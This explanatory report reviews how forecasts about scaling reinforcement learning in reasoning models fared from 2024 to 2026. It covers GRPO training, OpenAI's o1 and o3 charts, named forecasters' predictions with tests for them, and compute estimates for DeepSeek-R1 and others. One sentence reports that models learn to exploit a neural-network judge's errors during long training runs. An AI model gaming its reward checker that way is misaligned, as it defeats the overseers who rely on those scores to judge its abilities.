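# How forecasts of gains from scaling reinforcement learning in reasoning models fared, 2024 to 2026

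## How reasoning models are trained, and what the o1 charts showed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers build one in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. OpenAI made the idea famous on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1 and published two charts showing the model's accuracy rising with computing power.

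Over the next two years laboratory leaders and outside forecasters predicted that more computing power for RL would bring fast, sustained gains. Sceptics replied that RL only brings out abilities the model already has after pre-training, or that it yields too little for the computing power it uses for the gains to last. Both positions depend on how the training works and on what OpenAI did and did not publish.

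### Pre-training and the base model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which documented its R1 reasoning model far more fully than most competitors documented theirs, repeated this over 14.8 trillion tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods, describes pre-training as the most compute-intensive stage of building a language model and notes that it reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The tokens in a flawed proof on a web page, for example, count as much as those in a correct one.

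Pre-training produces the base model. It can continue a half-written solution plausibly because it has been trained on many solutions, but it has not been trained to favour correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, acknowledges how much RL depended on pre-training: the pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select and reinforce. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

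RL for language models predates o1. Much of chatbots' helpfulness is due to RL from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's comparisons between answers, supplies the reward. For reasoning models, most of the reward comes from more objective checks, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is the clearest example, because the company applied RL directly to the base model without first training it on worked solutions from humans. (R1 itself went through further rounds of training on examples.) At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program gave each mathematics attempt 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 if it did not, and checked code by running tests. The example below leaves out a separate reward for correct formatting.

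Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one problem and gets 4 right. The average reward in the group is 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average, is about 0.43. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

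Each right attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens in the four right attempts more probable and those in the twelve wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. To keep the step small, it caps how much any one update can gain by shifting probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself. The model then writes a new batch of attempts, and the process repeats.

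Wang and colleagues note that the method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update therefore reinforces the mistake as well as the fix.

The arithmetic also determines which problems are worth training on. If only 1 of the 16 attempts is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success changes the model much more than a routine one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of the algorithm, therefore trains only on problems where some attempts succeed and some fail. The training loop has changed little since. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still uses groups of 16 and proposes giving extra weight to right answers on hard problems.

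The model therefore learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves, which is one reason people suspect that RL can only strengthen abilities the model already has. This doesn't prove that they are right, because skills learned on easier problems may let the model solve a harder one later in the run.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, or roughly 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of that style.

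This training depends on a checker that is hard to fool. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it could not easily verify them. It also avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit the network's errors during long training runs.

### Training compute and inference compute

A developer can use computing power on a reasoning model at two stages. RL compute covers the training loop just described, including the millions of attempts the model writes along the way. The developer pays for it once, before release, and can spread the cost over all later users. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer questions, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. The developer pays for it at every use and usually passes the cost on through a price per token or a subscription.

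In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares spending compute on training to an employer giving staff more years of training, and spending it on inference to giving them more time for each task. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much total training compute as their base models, while their best results could take about 30 times as much inference compute.

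In practice, the gains from more RL training are hard to separate from the gains from longer chains of thought, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Part of the jump in accuracy came from letting the model write more, but someone who saw only the accuracy curve would credit it all to training.

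### OpenAI's announcement of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, to the public the same day. The headline results came from the AIME, which suits this kind of training well because each of its 15 problems has a whole number as its answer. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Both increases came from using more inference compute with the same model.

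o1 did far better than GPT-4o in competitive programming and physics, but people comparing answers to open-ended requests did not prefer o1-preview on some natural-language tasks.

Forecasters returned most often to two scatter plots on the page, which showed o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used in RL training (left) and the compute used in answering (right). In both, accuracy rose steadily in a nearly straight line. Ord reads both horizontal axes as covering almost exactly a factor of 100, with accuracy rising from about 33% to 66% on the training chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. He later used this difference in slope to estimate what RL compute is worth.

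The horizontal axes were logarithmic, which changes what a straight line means. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds a fixed amount of compute. On a logarithmic axis each step multiplies it. A straight line then has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase buys. On Ord's reading of the training chart, *b* is about 16 or 17. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 buys those points for 9 extra units; the next 16 or 17 points cost 90 extra units, and the next 900.

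The chart can be read optimistically, as a trend with no sign of levelling off. Forethought's essay instead calls the return disappointing, because costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant, and warns that the logarithmic axis makes the trend look better than it is. The essay adds that running an ordinary model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer also tends to give a near-straight line between about 20% and 80% accuracy. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but the published charts offer little evidence either way. The line can't stay straight forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the visible stretch is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

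*How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is more optimistic. It describes OpenAI's curves as much like those from pre-training, where returns were logarithmic but progress continued for years because developers kept multiplying the compute.

Whether they could do so again depended on how much compute the training had already used, which the charts did not show because OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes. A reader could see roughly how many times the compute had grown from the first dot to the last, but not how much compute any dot stood for. If the last dot on the training chart stood at a thousandth of the compute used in pre-training, OpenAI could increase RL compute tenfold three more times before matching pre-training. If it stood at half, further increases would soon become expensive. OpenAI also did not state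 whether it had held the length of the answers fixed along the training chart, so some of the improvement shown there may have come from extra compute at inference.

The announcement contained one remark about limits. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining" and that it was still investigating them, but it did not name them. Epoch AI later suggested that developers might run short of varied, difficult problems suitable for the training, and that skill gained on mathematics and code might not carry over to less well-defined tasks.

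### How evaluators score the models

Both of OpenAI's charts plot pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Evaluators usually average it over many attempts to reduce noise. The related measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard way to estimate it. The evaluator collects *n* attempts at a problem, counts the *c* that are right, and works out what fraction of all possible selections of *k* attempts would include a right one:

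pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the problem above, with 4 correct attempts out of 16, pass@1 is 25%. There are 1,820 ways to choose four attempts, and 495 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@4 is about 73%.

Two models can have the same pass@1 score but very different pass@k scores. If one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both score 50% on pass@1. At ten attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. The second model's coverage, meaning the set of problems it solves at least once within a given number of attempts, is about twice as large. RL could in principle make the second kind of model more reliable without adding any problems to its coverage, which is why pass@k became the main measure in the dispute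 over whether RL creates new abilities.

To assess capability beyond a single contest, forecasters mostly rely on two measures. The first is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates it from a suite of mostly software tasks, which it expanded to 228 in January 2026. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

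The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI explains that a model ranks higher by doing better on harder tests. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150.

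### Where a forecast can go wrong

If scores rise in a straight line, as o1's did, the total gain is the number of tenfold increases in compute multiplied by the points gained from each. A forecast of progress from RL therefore depends on at least two separate guesses, one for each number, and most forecasts add a third or a fourth.

1. How fast will RL compute grow? Multiplying it by ten is cheap while it is a sliver of the training budget. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole of training about five and a half times as expensive.
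2. How much will each increase buy? The slope could hold, flatten early, or differ from one training recipe to the next.
3. How capable will the resulting models be? A model can gain 50 points on the AIME and still be poor at a day's work on a large piece of software, so a forecaster can be right about the curve and wrong about its consequences.
4. Where does the ability come from? According to the elicitation claim, RL makes a model more likely to use abilities its base model already had and adds no new ones. If so, the base model sets a ceiling that no amount of RL compute will lift.

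## What was predicted, by whom, and how each prediction can be checked

Few forecasters separated those four questions. Many made claims about compute, returns and capability in one sentence, without naming a measure or a date. Anyone scoring such a forecast has to choose the measure and date themselves, and that choice can determine whether the forecast counts as correct.

### OpenAI's first statements, autumn 2024 to January 2025

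Soon after o1 came out, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed three of its developers. When asked about the chart of inference compute, Noam Brown said that OpenAI had found a dimension for scaling that was "so far pretty untapped" and that the ceiling was "a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". The interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, gives no figure for the ceiling and no date for reaching it. Brown also granted that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer, so even a flattening curve would fit his forecast.

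Hunter Lightman, a colleague, made a prediction that was closer to measurable. Lightman's own programming work took longer than the few minutes o1 spent thinking at a time. Lightman suggested that models that think for longer might take on more of that work, and added "we'll see". METR's time horizon later measured something similar, but it counts the time a human expert needs, which can differ a lot from the time the model spends.

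Brown's better-known forecast dates from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, three months after o1. "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue," Brown wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024). The evidence behind the forecast was o3's result on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. o3 solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for the best earlier models. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the benchmark, had thought that level was at least a year away, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. Another OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, credited o3's lead over o1 to more RL.

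Brown's "trajectory" could refer to the pace of releases or to the size of the gains. If a new model came out every three months with small improvements, his prediction would be true under the first reading and false under the second. Brown did not say which he meant or how long the trajectory would last. The three-month gap between announcements also does not show that OpenAI developed o3 in three months.

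Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told the Cisco AI Summit on 23 January 2025 that "we don't see any asymptote on scaling laws," as quoted on *o4*, a web page that tracks OpenAI's models. An asymptote is the score that a training run approaches but does not pass, however much compute the developer adds. The remark is compatible with almost any later result, because a company halfway up an S-shaped curve could truthfully say it saw no asymptote.

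### Amodei on spending, January 2025

At the end of that month, a few days after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the first forecast to put dollar amounts on RL. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the field was "very early on the scaling curve". Amodei wrote that every developer was still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains". He said companies were working "very quickly" to raise the figure to "hundreds of millions and billions". Going from $1 million to $1 billion would take three more tenfold increases.

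Amodei's prediction can be tested by checking whether any developer spends at least $100 million on the RL stage of a single model. He set no deadline, but "very quickly" suggests a year or two. Companies rarely publish such figures, so the check depends on outside estimates of compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Epoch AI calculates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the prices of the time. It also warns that the experiments needed to find good problems and rewards may cost far more than the main training run. The prediction is therefore more likely to hold if the test counts all spending on RL rather than only the main run.

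Amodei's prediction of "huge gains" is harder to check. He illustrated scaling with a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks for $1 million, 40% for $10 million and 60% for $100 million, but the figures were hypothetical and about training in general, not RL specifically. He also limited the demonstrated gains from RL to "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" and reasoning that resembles them.

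Amodei made another forecast in the essay, which later commentary has mostly overlooked. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models in early 2025 only because RL was still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up RL. If he was right, the number of companies close to the best model should have fallen as RL budgets grew. One rough check is whether the gap between the leading company and, say, the fifth on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has widened since 2025.

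On capability, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. The forecast period runs to the end of 2027, and RL is only one of the things that would have to go well. The wording also doesn't specify who would judge, or on which tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the same problem with Anthropic's similar forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and had to write a definition before putting the chance at around 6%. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes that it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions.

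### Altman's competitive programmer, early 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the early forecast that is easiest to check. In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, he said of how OpenAI's models ranked against human competitive programmers, who race to solve algorithmic puzzles, "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". He said the company's first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth in the world, a later one had reached the top 10,000, o3 was 175th, and an internal model was at about 50th.

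Altman's prediction comes true if, by 31 December 2025, an OpenAI model has a higher rating than every human on a contest site such as Codeforces, or beats the best humans in a live contest under the same rules. The two tests could give different results, because a company can estimate a rating privately by running its model on old contests with as much inference compute as it likes. Altman said "maybe", so he treated this as a serious possibility but gave no probability.

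Altman was more cautious about what such a result would mean, telling the same audience that RL "doesn't get better at everything". He also said that a lot of research remained before OpenAI had a real coding agent, a system that does software work by itself. A model could therefore reach first place and leave the broader forecasts largely untested.

### Two readings of o3, April 2025

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it wrote that large-scale RL had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pre-training of its GPT models (OpenAI, 2025). It reported that it still saw "clear performance gains" after increasing compute tenfold in both training and inference.

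The passage describes an observed trend and makes no dated forecast. Readers took it as a reason to expect the next tenfold increase to bring gains too. Testing that expectation requires comparing two models, or two stages of one run, that differ tenfold in RL compute but share a base model and produce answers of similar length. o1 and o3 may not share a base model. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had probably built o3 on GPT-4.1 and o1 on GPT-4o, though he judged the two base models to be fairly close in quality.

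In the same month, Yue and colleagues published the result that sceptics would cite most. They found that base models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as versions of the same models after RL. Other people turned this measurement into a forecast. If RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, gains should stop once the model solves nearly all of those on the first try. A few weeks later, Greenblatt raised this as an open question, asking whether RL's gains would "cap out soon" to the extent that this picture was true.

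To refute the elicitation claim, someone has to find problems that a model solves after RL but that its base model fails even in a very large number of attempts. Lucky guesses can make a base model appear to solve problems it can't. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. Tasks with many more possible answers, or a check on the reasoning as well as the answer, avoid this problem.

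The forecast of an early ceiling needs a separate test. Even if RL adds no new abilities, the ceiling could be far above current scores, because a base model may solve many more problems in thousands of attempts than in one. The ceiling could also rise with each new base model. The forecast fails if a model after RL solves a larger share of problems on its first attempt than its base model solves at least once in thousands of attempts.

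### Greenblatt's case for very fast progress, May 2025

Greenblatt's own position that spring was more optimistic, and more detailed than anything the companies had published. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he guessed that OpenAI had used about as much compute on o3's RL as on pre-training GPT-4. He thought the chips that companies already had would allow around 30 times more, or about one and a half steps the size of the one from o1 to o3. He also thought that a shortage of useful training tasks was holding developers back, but that they were fixing it quickly.

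Greenblatt also expected performance on tasks like software engineering to keep rising in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of RL compute "for at least the next 2 or 3 orders of magnitude". Together, the two guesses imply that developers would run out of spare compute before RL stopped improving performance. He accepted that progress might slow once the spare compute ran out.

Testing the claim about returns requires scores from models, or from stages of a single run, that span at least a hundredfold range of RL compute beyond o3's. The claim fails if gains per tenfold increase in compute shrink sharply within that range. The main obstacle is that companies do not publish the compute figures.

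The 8-hour time horizon that later discussion tied to his case comes from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which he wrote in August after GPT-5 came out, and does not appear in the May essay. The August piece describes what very fast progress "might have looked like" by then. METR would have measured a time horizon of 8 hours because RL had increased greatly and large training runs had worked well. Models would also have solved nearly everything in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, without extra inference compute, and scored perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

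The thresholds are clear, but Greenblatt published them after he knew the outcome. He had also considered the scenario plausible but had not called it the most likely one. A horizon well short of 8 hours in August 2025 would count only mildly against someone who had given very fast progress, say, one chance in four, and more heavily against anyone who had thought it likely.

### Josh You's two phases, May 2025

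Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, took a position between the optimists and the sceptics that same month. Judging by OpenAI's charts, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and followed it by about four months. Josh You reasoned that if developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, he argued, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

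Growth in RL compute would slow abruptly, from tenfold every four months (1,000-fold a year) to fourfold a year, at which rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute and nothing else changes, the yearly gain from RL should fall to about a fifth of what it was.

The forecast about compute comes true if at least one leading developer is using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training by around May 2026. It fails if RL compute is still a small fraction of pre-training compute by then, or if it keeps growing tenfold every few months well after reaching parity. You was less definite about capability. He said progress "may slow down" after RL compute catches up, but that better data and algorithms could keep it going, and that a shortage of suitable problems could stall it earlier. A slowdown on the ECI or in time horizons after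 parity would fit his forecast. Continued fast progress would refute it only if someone could show that RL compute was responsible.

Josh You also thought it "very likely" that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capabilities. A single later model with more RL compute and better scores would confirm this.

### Promises and narrower forecasts, summer 2025

Expectations of RL were at their highest in June and July. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) noted that laboratories were still spending much less on RL than on pre-training, and expected them to spend many billions of dollars more. They wrote that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is hard to check because they gave no date, did not define AGI, and said only "could", which allows for another training method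 proving necessary. METR had found that the length of coding tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months, and Patel and AJ also predicted, less prominently, that it would double faster outside coding. This forecast is easier to check, by measuring the length of tasks models can complete in other kinds of work.

On 9 July Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 and reported that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The run used more than ten times as much compute as earlier ones and produced what xAI called "smooth performance gains". According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company would continue "scaling reinforcement learning to unprecedented levels" and extend it from problems with checkable answers to complex real-world ones. The report on Grok 4 is evidence of how fast RL compute grew. The promise adds little, because xAI gave neither an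 amount nor a date, and any run slightly larger than the last would count as unprecedented.

Greenblatt had lowered his expectations by then, and his forecasts became easier to check. In July, shortly before GPT-5 came out, he gave a median estimate of 2.75 hours for its time horizon. He assumed that o3's 1.5 hours would double to 3 hours over the four months between the two releases, then subtracted a little because early reports suggested that GPT-5 would fall slightly below the trend. He would have regarded anything over 6 hours as a jump far above the trend.

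In August he predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for roughly the next two years, which implies a sevenfold rise between August 2025 and December 2026. He expected models to manage two-week tasks around the start of 2028. He was too optimistic if the doubling time proves to be near 210 days, the longer historical average he cited, and had become too cautious if it proves to be near 100. METR's current tasks can't test the later part of the forecast because its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours.

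Some optimists replied that companies had been increasing RL compute while training on poor environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result, and that good environments would bring a sudden jump. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Greenblatt forecast that better environments probably would not cause such a jump. He expected that they had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so the existing trend included their benefit. He estimates that even a fourfold improvement in training efficiency is worth only about half a year of progress. A doubling time well below 170 days soon after a known improvement in environments would be evidence against his forecast.

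### The sceptics of autumn 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI at Tesla, had expressed doubts about RL since 2024. When o3 was announced, The Decoder reported that he had pointed to o1's weakness on subjective tasks such as writing style and summarizing. In October 2025 he criticized RL more broadly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that learning from a single reward at the end of a long attempt was like "sucking supervision through a straw". Karpathy expected agents that could work like a human employee to take about a decade.

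The criticism of RL concerns efficiency and includes no number to check. The forecast about agents has a date of around 2035, so slow progress in 2026 would be consistent with it but could not confirm it. The forecast would fail early if companies began to use agents in place of newly hired remote staff across a wide range of jobs, with people checking the agents' work no more than they check a colleague's.

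A few days later, on 20 October, Ord made the most specific of the sceptical forecasts. From the slopes of OpenAI's two charts, he concluded that scaling RL compute improves performance much less than scaling inference compute does. One more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring "another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5", he wrote, but after that came "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He did not think RL could produce even one more improvement as large as the one from one GPT generation to the next.

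Tenfold increases in RL compute are bound to become expensive once RL costs about as much as pre-training, so the part of Ord's forecast about "cheap" increases is close to arithmetic. A developer could prove him wrong by going well beyond one more tenfold increase and getting gains large enough to justify the cost. A large improvement from better algorithms or a new base model would not refute his claim about RL compute.

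*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of Ord's essay, adds the prediction that most future gains from reinforcement learning (RL) will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. Outsiders can check this one more easily. If it is right, new models should beat old ones mainly by generating more tokens, so evaluators can compare successive models at the same number of tokens per answer. Large gains at equal length would be evidence against the prediction, provided that they came from RL compute.

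In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel described how laboratories were training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, this training would soon be pointless, and the approach of training on verifiable outcomes was "doomed". The argument is aimed at people who expect human-like AI soon and also favour scaling RL. It includes no prediction of how much the next increase in RL compute will improve models, so no benchmark result can test it directly.

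### Tests for the forecasts

Brown, Lightcap, OpenAI's release text for o3 and xAI's promise gave no amounts or dates, so no later result could clearly contradict them. The other main forecasts can be tested, but several lack a deadline or a threshold, so the reader has to choose one.

| Forecast | Part tested | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: RL spending will rise to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars | Compute | A developer spends at least $100 million, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, on the RL stage of one model within about two years |
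| Amodei, January 2025: fewer companies will be able to produce good reasoning models | Compute | The gap on the ECI between the leader and the companies behind it widens as RL budgets grow |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 | Capability | Such a system exists by the end of 2027, on a definition that the scorer must supply |
| Altman, early 2025: perhaps the top competitive programmer by the end of the year | Capability | An OpenAI model outranks every human by 31 December 2025 |
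| Sceptics citing Yue and colleagues, from April 2025: the base model sets the limit for RL | Source of ability | Fails if a model solves problems after RL that its base model misses in a very large number of attempts |
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research, May 2025: steady returns for at least two or three more orders of magnitude | Return | Gains per tenfold increase in RL compute hold up over at least a hundredfold range beyond o3 |
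| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025, with thresholds that Redwood Research published in August | Capability | A time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 |
| You of Epoch AI, May 2025: tenfold growth every few months, until RL compute meets total training compute | Compute | RL compute roughly equals pre-training compute at a leading developer by about May 2026, then grows much more slowly |
| You of Epoch AI, May 2025: progress may slow after that | Return and capability | ECI scores or time horizons rise more slowly after parity than before it |
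| Patel and AJ, June 2025: faster progress outside coding | Capability | Time horizons on other tasks double in under seven months |
| Greenblatt, July 2025: GPT-5 will be slightly below trend | Capability | METR measures a time horizon near 2.75 hours, and below 6 |
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research, August 2025: steady progress for two years | Capability | Time horizons double about every 170 days |
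| Karpathy, October 2025: working agents are about a decade away | Capability | Fails early if agents widely replace newly hired remote staff; otherwise open until about 2035 |
| Ord, October 2025: one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute | Compute and return | Fails if a developer goes well beyond tenfold and the extra RL compute brings gains that justify its cost |
| Ord, paper version: most further gains will need far more reasoning tokens | Return | Fails if extra RL compute brings large gains at equal answer length |

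## How fast RL compute grew

Developers have published few figures on RL compute, and they give them variously in FLOP, chip-hours, dollars, or multiples of an unstated baseline. But Amodei and Epoch AI's Josh You both predicted growth of a hundredfold or more, which would be visible even in data this rough.

### From o1 to o3

In the o3 livestream, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute figures included, but Epoch AI thinks they almost certainly covered RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart showed total training compute, that version would have had far too little pre-training to solve contest problems. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on top of barely started pre-training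 runs, which would make little sense.

The four-month gap that You used implies growth of 1,000-fold a year. But OpenAI released o3 seven months after announcing o1, which implies about 50-fold a year. Both rates are far higher than the growth rate of total training compute.

The chart shows only the ratio, so o3's RL could have cost $1 million or $100 million. Outsiders based their guesses on DeepSeek-R1, which was better documented and scored about as well as o1.

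### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

Ege Erdil made the first detailed estimate in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. Erdil multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the average length of an answer:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. Erdil allowed 8 FLOP per weight per token, half for writing the token and half for learning from it:

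2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

RL used roughly 20% as much compute as pre-training, which had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pre-training, RL would have cost around $1 million.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for R1-Zero of 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of pre-training.

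Most of the gap comes from two numbers that DeepSeek had not published when Erdil wrote. For the number of questions per training step and answers per question, Erdil used 1,024 and 64, taken from an earlier DeepSeek project, and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. The real numbers were 32 and 16, so R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers rather than the 524 million Erdil estimated.

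DeepSeek later published its costs in the *Nature* version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours (512 chips for a little over eight days), R1 took 41,000, and preparing examples for fine-tuning took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training of the base model at 2.664 million hours, so R1-Zero took 3.8% as many hours as pre-training, and the whole project took 5.5% as many. Khatri and colleagues were right about R1-Zero, and Erdil's figure of $1 million was more than three times too high.

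Training DeepSeek's R1 from its base model cost $294,000. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented that figure as the price of the model. The figure excludes the base model, which had already cost about $5.6 million, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used other chips.

### GPU time and FLOP

Erdil overestimated the number of attempts by a factor of 100. The cost estimate was only three or four times too high because Erdil also assumed that the chips did far more arithmetic per hour in RL than they actually did.

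In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so a GPU (graphics processing unit) can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of its time moving weights and stored context out of memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Attempts also vary in length, so some GPUs may be idle until the longest ones finish. Epoch AI put utilization, the share of a GPU's maximum FLOP that goes into useful work, at about 23% for the pre-training of DeepSeek's base model.

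With the true number of attempts, Erdil's formula implies that R1-Zero's RL run used roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training compute, if attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, and about 0.5% if they averaged 10,000. Since the run took 3.8% as much chip time as pre-training, each FLOP needed roughly 8 to 20 times as much chip time as in pre-training, and utilization was probably no more than a few per cent. Erdil had calculated that RL would cost as much as pre-training if utilization fell to about 5%, but had dismissed a figure that low as unrealistic.

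Other runs may have been more efficient. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, an RL stage that takes as many chip-hours as pre-training performs between about a seventh and just under half as many FLOP.

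A company can therefore truthfully say that it spent as much on RL as on pre-training, even if RL used only a fraction as much arithmetic. Chip-hours are the better unit for a forecast about spending, such as Amodei's. The forecast by You was about training compute, which Epoch AI counts in FLOP.

### Models that needed little RL

Two other developers published enough for Epoch AI to make estimates, and both used little compute for RL. The RL run for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the Meta model it was built on. The conversion assumes 30% utilization, so the true figure may be several times lower. The run used almost exactly as many chip-hours as all the post-training for R1.

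Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less RL compute. It was trained for 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the RL stage produced about 460 million tokens and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pre-training.

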